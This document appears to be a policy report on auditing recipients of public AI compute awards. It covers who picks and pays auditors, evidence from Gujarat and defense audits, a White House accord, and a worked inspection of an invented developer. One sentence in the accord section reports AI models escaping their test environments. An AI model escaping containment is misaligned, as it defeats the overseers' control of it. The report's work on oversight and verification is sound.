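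The team also has to decide which model to use. The recipient's own model may be the most convenient on its premises, but the public could object to using it to audit its own developer. The recipient, in turn, could object to a rival's model reading its files. The team can avoid both objections by bringing an open-weight model and running it without an outside connection. That model may be some months behind the best commercial ones, but this hardly matters for sorting job logs.

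## Hiring outside auditors to act for the government

An agency that lacks the specialists for an inspection can hire them from outside, as both the federal grant rules and the Genesis sample agreement allow. Deciding who chooses the auditor and who pays is harder, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever controls the next contract.

### Who chooses and who pays

Suppose a firm auditing the hospital translation company finds the 150,000 hours that went into the coding assistant. If the company chose the firm and pays its fee, the firm could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. It could keep its client happy without lying, by accepting the company's explanation that those jobs "failed" and not opening the checkpoints.

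The agency could instead assign a firm from its own list and make the company pay a fixed fee. The company then can't reward a lenient auditor with more work, and the audit doesn't depend on the agency's yearly budget. The agency should decide early how the fee will reach the auditor. US federal agencies generally have to pass money they receive to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it, so an agency that wants to collect the fees itself may need legislation.

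If the agency hires the firm directly, the firm acts as the agency's representative and uses the agency's right of access. The agency has to pay the firm, for example from the 1 or 2 percent of award value suggested earlier. This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because officials who promoted a compute programme may not want to hear that a prominent recipient misused it.

| | Developer chooses and pays | Agency assigns, developer pays | Agency hires and pays |
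| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the auditor's access comes from | Its contract with the developer | A term in the award that makes the developer admit it | The agency's own access right |
| Who can replace the auditor | Developer | Agency | Agency |
| Main temptation | Keep the client | Do as little as the fixed fee allows | Tell officials what they want to hear |

The word "external" doesn't make clear which arrangement a company means. The AI Now Institute classes audits by contracted vendors as "second-party" audits, and lists PwC and Deloitte among such vendors.

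### What happened when Gujarat reassigned its auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. The factories chose and paid the auditors, as most companies do with their accountants. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in a two-year trial covering 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

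The researchers randomly put 233 of the plants into the new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff repeated a random selection of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

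Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the share at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they visited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

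This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what it reports, and that companies respond to honest reports. But the plants received all the changes together, except the pay for accuracy, which was added later. The trial therefore can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements, so an agency that copied only the central pool might get a much smaller effect.

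The method should also work well for checking compute use. A second auditor can take a random fifth of the jobs the first one examined, trace the same job numbers through the same logs, and see whether the results match. Safety claims are harder to recheck because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree in good faith. An agency that paid auditors for accuracy on those claims might end up rewarding them for agreeing with each other.

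Assigning auditors at random also requires enough of them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough audit firms to draw lots. If an agency has three qualified AI auditors on its list and two already work for the developer, only one is left to draw. With so few auditors, the agency would do better to pick the firm itself and publish its reasons. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory that failed its audit, but an awarding agency has much less leverage over a developer once training is over.

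### Private accountants in defense audits

The US Defense Department runs a large programme that hires private auditors to work for the government. At the end of fiscal 2011, the Defense Contract Audit Agency had a backlog of more than 20,000 incurred-cost audits, some for costs dating back to 1996. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, Congress told the department to use private accountants for enough of these audits to clear the backlog by October 2020, and to keep an appropriate mix of government and private auditors after that.

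DCAA had largely cleared the backlog by the end of fiscal 2018, before the first private firms got their orders in March 2019, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025). DCAA officials mostly credited their practice of auditing only a sample of the lower-risk submissions. The private programme still went ahead, but on a smaller scale than DCAA had told Congress to expect.

| Fiscal year | Private audits planned | Private audits completed | Savings per dollar spent on them |
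| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 100 | 99 | $0.04 |
| 2021 | 200 | 133 | $0.10 |
| 2022 | 200 | 136 | $0.46 |
| 2023 | 200 | 117 | $0.83 |

The 485 completed audits made up 20 percent of all incurred-cost audits in those four years. DCAA had fewer to give out because it narrowed its rules on which submissions needed an audit and which suited a private firm. In November 2021 it calculated that it could assign private firms another 25 to 80 audits a year, but it decided against this, partly so that its regional offices would keep their knowledge of the work. An agency that audits AI developers should consider the same risk, since staff who never do inspections will find it hard to judge someone else's.

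A private audit cost about $45,000 on average, while a DCAA audit cost about $385,000. DCAA's own incurred-cost audits saved $2.38 per dollar spent, compared with 35 cents for private audits. Neither comparison is fair, because DCAA kept the riskiest and most complex audits for itself and its costs include screening every submission. The private price still gives a rough idea of what a simple accounting audit costs when a firm bids for it. It is about a seventh of the $328,000 estimated earlier for a full technical inspection.

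GAO concluded in May 2025 that the programme had helped DCAA put more of its staff on higher-risk work while its auditor workforce was shrinking. But DCAA had never formally assessed how it should use private firms in future, so it didn't know whether it had the right mix. GAO recommended that DCAA make this assessment and tell Congress the result. The department agreed to present a plan by 30 April 2026.

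#### How the department screened and supervised the firms

The law requires the firms to be free of conflicts of interest, follow the government's auditing standards, and use a contractor's confidential data only for the audit. They can't use that data to compete for other contracts, and their working papers become the department's property.

Each bidder also has to submit a past audit as a sample. In the ten orders GAO examined, the government rejected nine of the 50 bids because the sample wasn't good enough. A DCAA official monitors the winning bidder's work, and the department can cut the payment for a poor report or audit plan by 5 to 15 percent. Some contractors were reluctant to give data to private auditors, and an AI agency should expect the same problem.

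In GAO's sample, DCAA's monitors scored 57 audits by the firms against checklists of at least 91 items, and each audit met at least 96 percent of the requirements.

#### The inspector general's evaluation

The DoD Inspector General read the working papers and came to a much less favourable view. Its *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) found that 11 of the 16 private audits it covered broke government auditing standards.

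In eight audits, the firm lacked enough evidence for its conclusions. One firm accepted $92 million in labour costs as reasonable because someone had approved the timesheets. An approved timesheet shows only that a supervisor signed off on the hours. The firm could have checked whether the pay was reasonable by comparing it with salary surveys.

Four audits had poor samples. One firm tested 59 transactions under a method that allowed for no errors, found three, and didn't enlarge the sample as the method required. In another case, the contractor had claimed $5 million in computing costs, and the firm drew its sample from only $1.9 million of them, which could easily happen in an AI audit. The firm told the inspector general that the $1.9 million was the amount on the three largest contracts, but that doesn't explain why it ignored the rest.

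In all 11 audits, the firm kept inadequate documentation and failed to ask managers required questions about earlier findings, investigations or lawsuits.

Six of the inspector general's 16 audits were also in GAO's sample, and all six had scored 96 percent or more on DCAA's checklist. Only five of the 16 met the standards, so at least one of those high-scoring audits must have broken them. The checklists covered items such as arithmetic, grammar and distribution lists, but not whether the evidence supported the conclusions. A DCAA representative said the contract gave its monitors no authority to check compliance with the standards. The inspector general disagreed, citing other passages in the same contract.

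DCAA rejected the recommendations. It accepted that some of the documentation could have been better but considered the evidence sufficient. It also argued, perhaps correctly, that these were low-risk audits and that more checking would raise costs and drive small firms out of the programme. The inspector general had deliberately picked audits with high costs and few questioned amounts, so the 69 percent failure rate can't be applied to all 485 audits. The evidence also doesn't show whether private firms are worse than government auditors, because it includes no similar review of DCAA's own audits.

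The government chose and paid these audit firms, so they did not have to please the organizations they audited. Several of their audits were still weak, even though the firms worked in an established profession with detailed standards and had passed a peer review. An agency that hires AI testers will need at least one employee who can read the testers' working papers and has written authority to reject them.

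### The White House accord

The leading AI companies will soon have outside auditors that they hire themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed to four layers of control:

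1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
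4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list. Both are Elon Musk's companies.

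#### What the accord leaves open

The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, weak controls that work as designed could get a good report. The timing makes this worse, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check.

The accord lists no records, systems or model weights that the auditor must see. It calls for an "independent" auditor, but has no rule on who sets the fee, how long a firm may keep the same client, or whether it can sell the company other services. The reports go to the board committee. No term requires the company to publish them or show them to the government, although the signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence in the technology. As Stan notes, the accord also sets no deadline for the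 auditors to finish.

#### The arguments about it

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, as Duball reported. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord as deliberately light-touch self-regulation. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from others that undercut them.

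The companies defend this as a first step, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump's adviser David Sacks was happier with it as it stands and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord also had a practical reason. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects its language about hacking with recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models got out of their test environments. Voluntary audits can begin within weeks, while Congress remains at an impasse over AI rules. They should also create paying work for AI auditors, so agencies may have more firms to choose from in two years.

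The accord doesn't help much with a public compute award, though it is probably better than nothing. If one of the six companies trained a model on a Department of Energy machine, its auditor under the accord would have no duty to check how it used the computing hours or what it promised the department. The company might still offer the auditor's report in place of an inspection, and the department should decide in advance how to respond.

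### Proposals to accredit AI auditors

An agency could choose an auditor more easily if someone had already checked which firms are competent. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan that the AI researcher Deborah Raji presented in 2021. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards for their work and oversee audits. Regulators would arrange for certified auditors to access company data, and a national incident reporting system would help prioritize audits.

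This plan's strength is that it combines certification with access, since certification alone doesn't give an auditor access to a developer. A compute award could provide that access, and the board could track the quality of each audit firm's work across many clients, which a single agency does badly.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for AI auditors. It would be most useful to an awarding agency if it recorded each firm's past audits, clients and errors as well as its qualifications. If the large developers pay for most of it, the conflict of interest moves from the auditors to the clearinghouse that accredits them.

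*Outsider Oversight* warns that unclear scope and standards may make an AI audit unfocused and expensive, and that companies could ignore what the auditor finds. The award has to deal with both problems, because accreditation does little about either. The defense programme is another reason for caution about accreditation, because its firms had the equivalent. The agency might learn more from a practical test, such as giving each candidate a set of training records with some diverted hours hidden in them and seeing who finds the hours.

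The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework that assumes a new system of private assessors, points out that with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently. That is a good argument for having the government do frontier safety testing, if it can recruit the testers. Public compute programmes, however, have hundreds of recipients, most of them small, and most of the work is checking logs and records. A mixed arrangement suits these programmes better, with private firms doing the routine audits and government staff doing the few that involve dangerous abilities or secret information.

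### Terms to require before relying on a private report

A recipient will sometimes already have a recent audit by a good firm, and it would be wasteful to repeat all of it. The agency can accept such a report for particular questions, such as who has access to the stored weights, if the firm worked under terms like these:

- The agency chose the firm or approved it in advance. The recipient can't dismiss it without the agency's consent, and the fee doesn't depend on the result.
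- The firm has disclosed everything it received from the recipient in the past three years, including consulting fees, shares and free use of models. It sells the recipient no other services during the audit.
- The agency wrote or approved the questions, and they refer to the promises in the award and to named versions of the model.
- The firm could see at least what the agency itself is entitled to see. Its report names the assurance level it reached, each request the recipient refused, and each statement the firm accepted without checking.
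- The agency saw the sampling plan before the work began. The inspector general recommended this for defense audits because a bad sample is cheap to fix at that stage and nearly useless afterwards.
- The full report went to the agency and the recipient on the same day. The recipient could add comments but couldn't change the findings.
- The agency can read the working papers, on the recipient's premises if they contain secrets, and can have someone else repeat a random part of the work.
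- The firm has signed a confidentiality agreement that the recipient can enforce.

Reports under the White House accord probably won't meet several of these terms, including the first. The agency could still use a report to identify possible problems, much as DCAA would use a company's internal audits if it could get them.

The award should also state that the agency keeps its right of access after accepting a private report. Otherwise a recipient could commission a friendly audit each year and use it as grounds to refuse the government's auditors.

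## Carrying out an inspection: a worked example

The developer, agency and events in this example are invented. An AI company called Tarnbrook received 10 million hours on H100 chips at a public computing centre, worth $30 million at $3 an hour. In return, it promised to use the hours only for training a model called Heron, to report Heron's deployments every year, and to follow version 2.1 of its own safety framework. The award uses the access, notice and objection clauses suggested earlier. Tarnbrook filed its final report thirty months ago.

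### Step 1: plan the inspection

The team first turns each promise into a question it can answer with evidence, such as whether all 10 million hours went into Heron or whether the deployment list is accurate and complete. GAO's *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, an older edition of the federal rules, suggests this approach. Tarnbrook's framework contains dozens of commitments, so the team picks one to test properly. This commitment requires Tarnbrook to test the exact version of a model for cyberattack skills before releasing it. The team chooses it because it includes a numerical limit and breaking it could do real harm.

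The team has the six specialists from the earlier cost estimate, including a cluster engineer from a computing centre that Tarnbrook didn't use.

The auditor collects the centre's job log before Tarnbrook hears of the inspection. In the notice, the auditor can then request the settings file for each job number, along with the training log, checkpoints, model registry, serving records and safety test results. The auditor also requests interviews with the people who ran the training and approved the release.

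Delay is the main risk at this stage. Tarnbrook may delete its intermediate checkpoints three years after its final report, and that date is six months away, so the notice requires it to preserve them until the inspection ends. The team also records when each item was requested, due and received. If Tarnbrook has sent hundreds of policy documents by week four but no checkpoints, the team should treat that as a warning and escalate the request.

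A poor audit plan is an even earlier warning. GAO describes a private firm in the defense audit programme that couldn't produce adequate plans for most of its audits. The government ended the firm's order and gave the work to its own auditors, who finished on time.

### Step 2: reconcile the compute

The auditor needs two estimates, and the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for each in its guidelines on the AI Act. The first estimates how many arithmetic operations the awarded chips could have done:

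10 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 1.42 × 10^25 operations

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. The 0.40 is the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the auditor expects the chips to reach. The second formula estimates how many operations Heron needed, given its 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 8 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learned from):

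6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 operations

The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Heron accounts for about two-thirds of the computation the award could have produced, which leaves about 3.3 million chip-hours unaccounted for.

This gap doesn't prove anything yet, because the auditor assumed the 40 percent utilisation. At 27 percent, Heron would have used the entire award. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s, a similar chip with slower connections. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56 percent on H100s. At that rate, more than half of Tarnbrook's hours would be missing.

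The second formula can also mislead, because it assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters that uses only 23 billion of them on each token. Entering the larger number would overstate the computing about 21 times, which could hide many diverted hours. The auditor therefore checks Heron's design in its settings file.

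#### Explanations for the missing third

| Explanation | Innocent or troubling? | Record that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chips ran below 40 percent utilisation | Innocent | Tokens per second in the training log, confirmed by a short re-run |
| The chips repeated calculations to save memory | Innocent | Heron's settings file |
| Jobs crashed and restarted | Innocent | The centre's error codes and restart times |
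| Tarnbrook trained Heron further after the main run | Innocent | Settings and checkpoints from the later jobs |
| Tarnbrook ran small experiments for Heron | Innocent, if the award allows them | Settings files dated before the design decisions they informed |
| Tarnbrook trained another model | Troubling | Settings files and checkpoints |
| Tarnbrook used Heron to write training data for another product | Troubling | Storage records showing where the output went |
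| Tarnbrook let another company use its account | Troubling | Login records |

Some innocent explanations could account for a large gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated many calculations. The same proportion would explain Tarnbrook's whole gap. Later training can also use a lot of compute. In Reflection's largest reinforcement learning job, in which the model learned from its own attempts at tasks, about 80 percent of the resources went to running the model, which the simple formula leaves out.

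Crashes probably explain less of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, but Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful work. If Tarnbrook blamed the whole gap on crashes, the auditor should ask for strong evidence.

#### The account by activity

The Commission lets developers leave failed experiments, safety tests and repeated calculations out of their compute estimates. These exclusions may suit a law that uses compute to judge how capable a model is, but an award auditor has to account for every hour. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that even regulators should count repeated calculations and abandoned work, because developers could exploit the exclusions. They recommend an itemised report that describes each activity and shows how the developer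 calculated its compute.

The auditor asks Tarnbrook for such a report and checks it against the job log. Heron's training log shows 2.4 million tokens a second on 8,192 chips, which works out to 36 percent utilisation and 7.6 million chip-hours for the main run. This speed already reflects any time the chips spent repeating calculations, so the auditor doesn't add a separate allowance.

| Activity | Chip-hours | Evidence |
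| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron's main run | 7.6 million | Training log, job log, re-run samples |
| Crashes and restarts | 0.5 million | Error codes and engineers' notes |
| Heron's later training | 0.9 million | Settings files and checkpoints |
| Experiments for Heron | 0.6 million | Settings files |
| Jobs named "failed-misc" | 0.4 million | Job log only |
| Total | 10.0 million | Matches the centre's usage total |

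The last check compares the sum of all jobs with the total billed hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends it for cloud companies that report their customers' computing. In this inspection, it shows that no job is missing from the account, but not that Tarnbrook described the jobs honestly.

The "failed-misc" jobs look suspicious. They ran on 1,024 chips for sixteen days without an error code, and a job that really fails usually stops much sooner. The auditor asks for their settings files.

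#### Checking for staged records

Tarnbrook could have written a false training log to make diverted hours look like part of Heron's main run. Staged records often look too tidy. At Reflection, the engineer on duty noted each failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and the fix. A similar logbook for Heron should have entries at all hours and include attempted fixes that didn't work. If every file dates from the week after the notice, someone may have produced them for the inspection.

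*SciCheck* (2026) describes a stronger check that has to start during training. The developer first commits to its checkpoints by recording hashes of them. A random draw then decides which segments of the run a verifier will repeat, so the developer can't prepare only those segments. The verifier restarts training from the saved checkpoint and measures how close the resulting weights are to those the developer recorded.

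Tarnbrook's award required this. Tarnbrook saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, dividing the run into 2,000 segments, and the centre drew 20 segments for it to keep. Reflection's full checkpoints took 7.7 terabytes each, so one for Heron would take roughly 3 terabytes. Keeping all 2,000 would have been expensive, because they would take about 6 petabytes. The auditor repeats two of the saved segments, using about 3,800 chip-hours for each, and both repeats produce weights close to the recorded ones.

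Checking two segments can't rule out forgery in a small part of the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding lightweight tests of every segment. It also notes that a developer may lack the computing power to forge a run if its other computing is accounted for. An auditor can't rely on this limit at Tarnbrook, which owns chips outside the award.

### Step 3: sample the deployments

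Tarnbrook's latest deployment list has 1,000 entries, each giving a customer, a product, a model version, and the start and end dates of service. The auditor draws 59 entries at random, compares them with the serving records, and finds that all 59 match.

If 5 percent of a large list were faulty, each random entry would have a 95 percent chance of being correct. The chance of drawing 59 correct entries in a row would be:

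0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the entries are faulty. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), from the inspector general of the US housing department, recommends a slightly larger sample of at least 65 items for the same confidence and error rate. If all 300 entries in a larger sample are correct, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 1 percent, according to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

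#### Why the sample misses rare breaches

"Fewer than 5 percent" could still mean 49 faulty entries, and even one could matter if it hides a customer the award forbids. Suppose that exactly two of the 1,000 entries are faulty. The chance that a sample of 59 misses both is:

(941 ÷ 1,000) × (940 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.885

The sample therefore has only about an 11 percent chance of catching at least one. The auditor would have to check 777 entries to raise that to 95 percent. The chance is a little higher with a shorter list. In GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a sample of 60 has a 22.6 percent chance of catching at least one of two errors among 500 records.

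Rare breaches therefore need targeted checks. The auditor writes a short program to compare the end date in each of the 1,000 entries with the serving records. It finds two customers whose service continued after its listed end date. Both had bought Heron through the same reseller. The auditor also examines the customers with the most traffic, those with foreign owners, and any entries that Tarnbrook changed after the notice. HUD OIG's guide requires auditors to report every exception, so both errors go into the report even if they are harmless.

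A sample drawn from Tarnbrook's list also can't reveal a deployment that Tarnbrook left off the list. The auditor therefore draws a second sample from the serving records and checks that each service in it appears on the list. This works only if the serving records are complete, so the auditor compares the total traffic they show with Tarnbrook's customer bills.

#### When the auditor accepts a summary

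Tarnbrook offers to save time by showing the auditor a dashboard of its deployments. If the dashboard draws its data from the same list, all 59 entries will match even if the list is wrong. The calculation above covers only the chance that a faulty entry gets into the sample, not how the auditor treats it. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, makes the same distinction.

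An official can spot this mistake by choosing one entry from the auditor's working papers and asking for the record that supports it. If the auditor can produce only a screenshot of the dashboard, nobody has checked the entry.

### Step 4: test one safety promise

Tarnbrook's framework requires it to run 200 cyberattack exercises on the exact model version it plans to release. If the model solves more than 20, Tarnbrook can't release it until its safety committee approves extra safeguards.

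An auditor who read only the documents would conclude that Tarnbrook had kept its promise. A test report dated 3 May records 14 solved exercises, the committee approved the release on 5 May, and Heron went on sale on 20 May.

In the interviews, two managers say that Tarnbrook tested the version it released. The auditor asks an engineer the more open question of what the team did between the test and the release. The engineer remembers training Heron for nine more days because it kept failing to follow instructions. The model registry supports this account, since the tested and released weights have different hashes. The managers may have made an honest mistake, because both versions had the same name.

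The machine-learning researchers then run the exercises themselves, five times for each version.

| Version and access | Average exercises solved |
| --- | --- |
| Released version, through the public service | 6 |
| Tested version, using the weights | 16 |
| Released version, using the weights | 22 |

The public service scores lowest because its filters block many of the requests. Tarnbrook's framework sets a limit for the model itself, so the relevant tests are those using the weights. The released version's five scores ranged from 19 to 25, so a single run could have put it on either side of the limit. Before seeing any scores, the team should write down how many runs it will do. Otherwise, it could be tempted to stop when it gets the result it expected.

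### Step 5: write the finding and hear the reply

Government auditors build a finding from a criterion, a condition (what the auditor found), a cause and an effect. Which of the four a finding needs depends on what the audit set out to answer, according to Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*. An inspection that starts now would follow the federal rules in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which covers performance audits begun since 15 December 2025.

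The auditor sends Tarnbrook a draft, and Tarnbrook makes two objections. It argues that the extra nine days of training changed only how well Heron followed instructions. It also points out that the researchers let the model take 100 actions in each exercise, although the framework's test allows only 50.

The auditor rejects the first objection because the framework requires a test of the exact version and makes no exception for small changes. The second objection is correct, so the researchers repeat the test with 50 actions. The released version solves 17 exercises on average, which is below the limit.

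| Element | Draft finding | Final finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion | Tarnbrook must test the exact version it releases, and add safeguards if it solves more than 20 exercises | Tarnbrook must test the exact version it releases |
| Condition | Tarnbrook released an untested version, which solved 22 | Tarnbrook released an untested version |
| Cause | The release form has a box for the test but no space for the version's hash | The same |
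| Effect | The committee approved a model that exceeded the limit, without extra safeguards | The committee relied on results from a different version |

The final finding is narrower but much harder to dispute. The 100-action result still belongs in the report as an observation, because an attacker won't stop at 50 actions. The agency could cite it when asking for a better test in the next award.

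Any cause given in the report also needs evidence. The auditor checked the form and found that Tarnbrook had made the same mistake with an earlier release. Without that finding, calling Tarnbrook careless would have been a guess, and the auditor would have needed to leave the cause open.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. The working papers should show whether a finding changed because the company corrected an error or because it unduly influenced the auditor. In this case, they contain a new test result that explains the change. If a finding gets milder after a meeting and the file contains no new evidence, the agency should ask the auditor why.

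### Step 6: deal with a refusal

Tarnbrook still hasn't provided the settings files for the 400,000 "failed-misc" hours. After two reminders, its lawyer writes that the jobs belonged to a confidential commercial project and are outside the scope of an inspection of Heron.

This dispute about scope is fairly easy to resolve because the access right covers all work that used the awarded compute. Tarnbrook's explanation has also changed, since the jobs' names describe them as failures. The auditor notes the contradiction but doesn't treat it as proof.

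The auditor sends a formal written request with a deadline, and Tarnbrook takes its objection to the neutral decision-maker. While the objection is pending, Tarnbrook must send the auditor a hash of each disputed file, but it sends hashes for only some of the jobs. The missing hashes are a bad sign, so the auditor immediately asks whether the files for those jobs still exist.

The rest of the inspection continues during the dispute so that Tarnbrook can't use a weak objection to delay the interviews and model tests. The decision-maker rules in the agency's favor after nine working days.

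Tarnbrook then produces settings files covering 250,000 hours, which show that it trained a coding model called Kestrel. Tarnbrook admits that it deleted the files for the other 150,000 hours more than a year earlier, although the award required it to keep them. If it had refused again, the agency would have used the remedies listed in the award.

Because of the Kestrel files, the auditor also has to reopen the deployment check and find out where Kestrel runs. Kestrel used awarded compute, so Tarnbrook should have included it in its yearly list. The earlier samples came from Heron's list and serving records, so they could not have revealed the omission.

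The final report values the hours spent on Kestrel at $750,000 and records a breach of the award. It records the missing files as a separate finding, covering hours worth $450,000. The auditor can't conclude that those hours also went into Kestrel, however likely that seems, because the job log shows only when the jobs ran and how many chips they used. The report states this limit and lists each of Tarnbrook's statements that the team accepted without checking.
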